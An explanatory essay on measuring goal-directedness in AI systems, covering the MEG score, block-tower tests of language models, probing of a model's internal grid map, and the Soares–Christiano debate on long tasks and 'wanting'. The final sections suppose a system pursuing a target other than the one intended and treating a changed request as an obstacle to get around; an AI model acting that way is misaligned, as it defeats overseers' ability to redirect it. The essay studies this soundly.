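The number β (beta) says how strongly the goal guides the choice. At 0 the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows it makes the better choice more and more reliably. We pick the β that best predicts the real mouse, and compare the result with guessing:

MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of [ln(predicted probability of the action taken) − ln(1 / number of actions)]

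For our mouse the best β is ln 2, about 0.69, which gives a predicted 80% chance of going to the cheese. The average logarithm is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's score is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 95% | 0.49 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the top score too, because its record is just as hard to explain as an accident. MacDermott notes that one could make the score negative for any system that does worse than chance.

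If a system makes several decisions, we add up their contributions. A system that makes ten choices between two options can therefore score up to 6.9, so a higher score on a longer task doesn't necessarily mean the system pursues the goal more strongly. Multiplying all the utilities by the same number doesn't change the score, and a system always scores zero for an outcome it can't affect.

When we don't know the goal, we can search for the utility function that gives the highest score. MacDermott tried both versions in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid where an agent tries to reach the top right corner without falling off a cliff along the top edge. 30% of the time, wind blows the agent an extra square up.

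In one experiment, the agent followed the best policy but sometimes took a different action. Its goal-directedness score for the goal its designers had given it was 2.4 when it deviated 10% of the time, 0.20 at 50% and 0.008 at 90%. When the researchers searched for the goal instead, the scores were 26.1, 2.9 and 0.09.

In another experiment, the agent always followed the best policy, but the researchers made the target bigger and so easier to reach.

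| Squares in the target | Score for the designers' goal | Score with a search for the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the designers' goal mostly fell, since doing well at an easy task is weaker evidence that a system is pursuing it. The other score stayed high because the agent kept heading for the nearest target squares, and a goal of reaching just those squares predicted its path very well. The search can miss the best explanation, so the true scores may be higher than the ones it finds.

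The drop from 37.8 with no lapses to 2.4 with 10% is surprisingly steep. This is probably because the formula assumes disastrous mistakes are much rarer than harmless ones, whereas this agent was as likely to lapse beside the cliff as anywhere else. A few careless steps at the edge would then count heavily against the idea that it was trying to avoid falling.

The score also depends on which outcomes we consider. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the top score if performing those actions can count as its goal, so measuring how far a language model aims at producing its own text would tell us little. A system may also score low because we left out the outcome it aims for. MacDermott therefore treats the score as a measure of the evidence that a system has goals, and a low score doesn't show that it lacks them.

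The score also can't always separate a goal from the steps towards it. If a system's actions affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, the system must score at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the final one. For example, a mouse that wants cheese and can get it only by reaching the right-hand square will score at least as high for reaching the square as for getting the cheese.

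### A frozen policy with a top score

In the earlier ice example, going right gives a mouse a 70% chance of cheese and going left gives it a 30% chance, so going right is the only optimal policy. A clockwork mouse that always goes right gets the top score of 0.69. A real mouse that has learned to go right, and would switch to going left if we changed the ice, gets the same score. A mouse that chooses at random gets zero.

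Yet the clockwork mouse would fail the causal test, because nothing could make it change its policy. MEG measures how well a goal predicts what a system does in the conditions it meets, and in these conditions the two mice do the same thing, so they score the same. If the cheese were on the left only half the time and the mouse could see where it was, the clockwork mouse would score zero, because the goal of getting cheese would no longer predict its choices better than guessing.

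We can distinguish the two mice on the ice by changing the ice so that it usually carries them to the opposite side, then scoring them again. Here I use the version of the score that is negative when a mouse does worse than chance.

| Mouse | Usual ice | Reversed ice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes right | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Adapts to the ice | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Chooses at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

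The average gives both conditions equal weight. If the ice were reversed only a tenth of the time, the clockwork mouse would average 0.55, so the score still depends on the weights we choose. MacDermott suggests that scoring systems after interventions may solve the problem, but leaves this to future work. He also points out that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one different move at the start takes them to different parts of their environment.

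### Trying and being able

A low score can come from weak pursuit or from poor ability. Suppose a mouse always goes where it smells cheese, but its sense of smell is right only 80% of the time. It reaches the cheese as often as a mouse that always smells the cheese correctly but loses interest 20% of the time. The first mouse scores 0.19 if we predict its choices from where the cheese is, and 0.69 if we predict them from what it smells.

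Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by asking how fully a model uses the abilities it has. Their measure is:

goal-directedness = (actual result − result of random actions) / (best result its abilities allow − result of random actions)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of four blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A random pair averages 15 cm and the best pair averages 17 cm. Suppose a model measures blocks well enough to average 16.8 cm but averages only 16.2 cm. It beats a random pair by 1.2 cm when it could have beaten it by 1.8 cm, so its goal-directedness is 1.2 / 1.8, or about 0.67. A model that measured badly could still score 1 if it did as well as its measuring allowed.

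Each measurement is noisy, with a typical error of 10% of the block's height, but the model may measure any number of times. Everitt and colleagues first asked each model only to find the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the tower with errors of that size to estimate what the model could have achieved.

Three other tasks worked similarly. In the first, the model knew the blocks' heights and had to divide the blocks between two towers so that the shorter tower was as tall as possible. The second also required building the towers, with a 20% chance that any action would go wrong and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia. The third combined everything, including measuring the blocks. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs per task for each of three,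 four and five blocks. Newer models have since replaced all of them.

Most of the models didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but they seemed to fall slightly short on the tasks that involved measuring. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking them.

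More able models did not always use their abilities more fully. No model did the combined planning and building task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to the best their abilities allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building towers as instructed, yet did no better than the others when they also had to plan.

The Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the separate steps in one long conversation than when they had to manage the whole task themselves. So having more text to keep track of wasn't the main reason models did worse on larger tasks. Encouraging a model to "really go for it" helped, but didn't close the gap. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something fairly stable about them.

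The method assumes that a model tries its hardest on the separate steps. A model that took one careless measurement every time would seem fully goal-directed but low in ability. Stopping early could also serve another goal, if the model had been trained to keep its answers short. Everitt and colleagues measured only the pursuit of the goal in the instructions.

It can also be unclear what counts as an ability. On the reversed ice, the clockwork mouse gets cheese 30% of the time, a random mouse 50% and an adaptable one 70%. Judged against the adaptable mouse, the clockwork mouse scores (0.3 − 0.5) / (0.7 − 0.5) = −1. But if we say it can't go left, then 30% is the best it can do, and it scores 1.

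### Mistakes that make sense from the inside

A system may also fail because it represents its surroundings incorrectly. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for such cases inside GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose internals researchers can inspect. The model was given a text map of a grid and moved one square at a time towards a target. It chose the best available move 97.3% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

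The researchers then trained a small network to decode the model's representation of each square from its internal activations. The resulting map was about 75% accurate. It usually placed the target within two squares of its true position but often missed walls. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map.

This suggests that the model was often moving sensibly toward where it represented the target. But some of those moves must have matched the recovered map by luck, because there were only four possible moves and often more than one good one. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better overall than they fitted the recovered map. Altering the activations in a single layer didn't change the model's choices, so the researchers haven't shown that the recovered map guides its behaviour.

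Arghal and colleagues also added objects that looked useful but weren't. When a key opened a door on the way to the target, the model fetched the key and reached the target every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. The goal set by its instructions was therefore not the only influence on its behaviour. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

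### Whether finishing long tasks amounts to wanting

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* that a system can't be good at long tasks without persistently pursuing its target. Large projects run into surprises that nobody could have listed in advance. A system that switched to another goal after each surprise would rarely finish, so one that finishes reliably must keep returning to its target. Soares considers this almost a tautology. He calls the behavior wanting "in the behaviorist sense" and makes no claim about what goes on inside the system.

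Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose a project involves 100 surprises, and any one of them can ruin it.

| Chance of coping with each surprise | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

A system that usually finishes such projects must cope with nearly everything that happens along the way. If it copes by changing its behaviour, it is goal-directed under the counterfactual definition, at least for the length of the project and for the kinds of surprises that arise during it.

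Some experimental evidence also supports a link. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports that models' scores on a simple test of adaptability correlated at 0.95 with their scores on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. The results are preliminary, and a model that is better at everything would do well on both tests, so the correlation doesn't show that programming skill comes from a stronger tendency to pursue goals.

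Some long tasks involve few surprises. Soares gave the example of writing a series of books full of foreshadowing. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied under *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* that a writer could decide what will happen, write it down, and then add the hints. He agreed that more powerful systems are more likely to want things in this sense, but thought Soares had overstated the connection. Another commenter predicted that AI systems would write such books without pursuing any goal across different situations.

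Critics also pointed out that the target may come from the request. Suppose we repeatedly ask a language model how to achieve something given the latest obstacles, and a machine carries out its suggestions. Together, the model and the machine keep returning to the target, but they will pursue something else if we ask for it tomorrow. They can do this even if the model has no target of its own that persists between requests.

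Defenders of Soares answered that a system that wants whatever it is asked to want still wants something. They argued that wanting comes in degrees, and that suitably trained and prompted language models already want things to some degree. This is consistent with the counterfactual definition, which doesn't restrict where a goal comes from. But it makes the conclusion less alarming, because a system can be very persistent about a task and still drop it when told to.

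Soares also claimed that the target a system ends up pursuing needn't be the one its designers trained it for or asked for. Humans, for example, evolved to want things that led to more descendants, but then invented birth control. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin are a small example in machines. This claim needs its own evidence, because a system could finish every long task it was given whether or not it was pursuing the target its designers intended.

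To find out whether a system takes its target from the request or has one of its own, we could change the request halfway through a task. If the request set its target, the system should turn to the new task. If it had its own target, it might treat the new request as an obstacle and look for a way around it. But such a system could also comply because complying served its own target for the moment, so we would have to repeat the test in circumstances where switching tasks would stop it from reaching that target.
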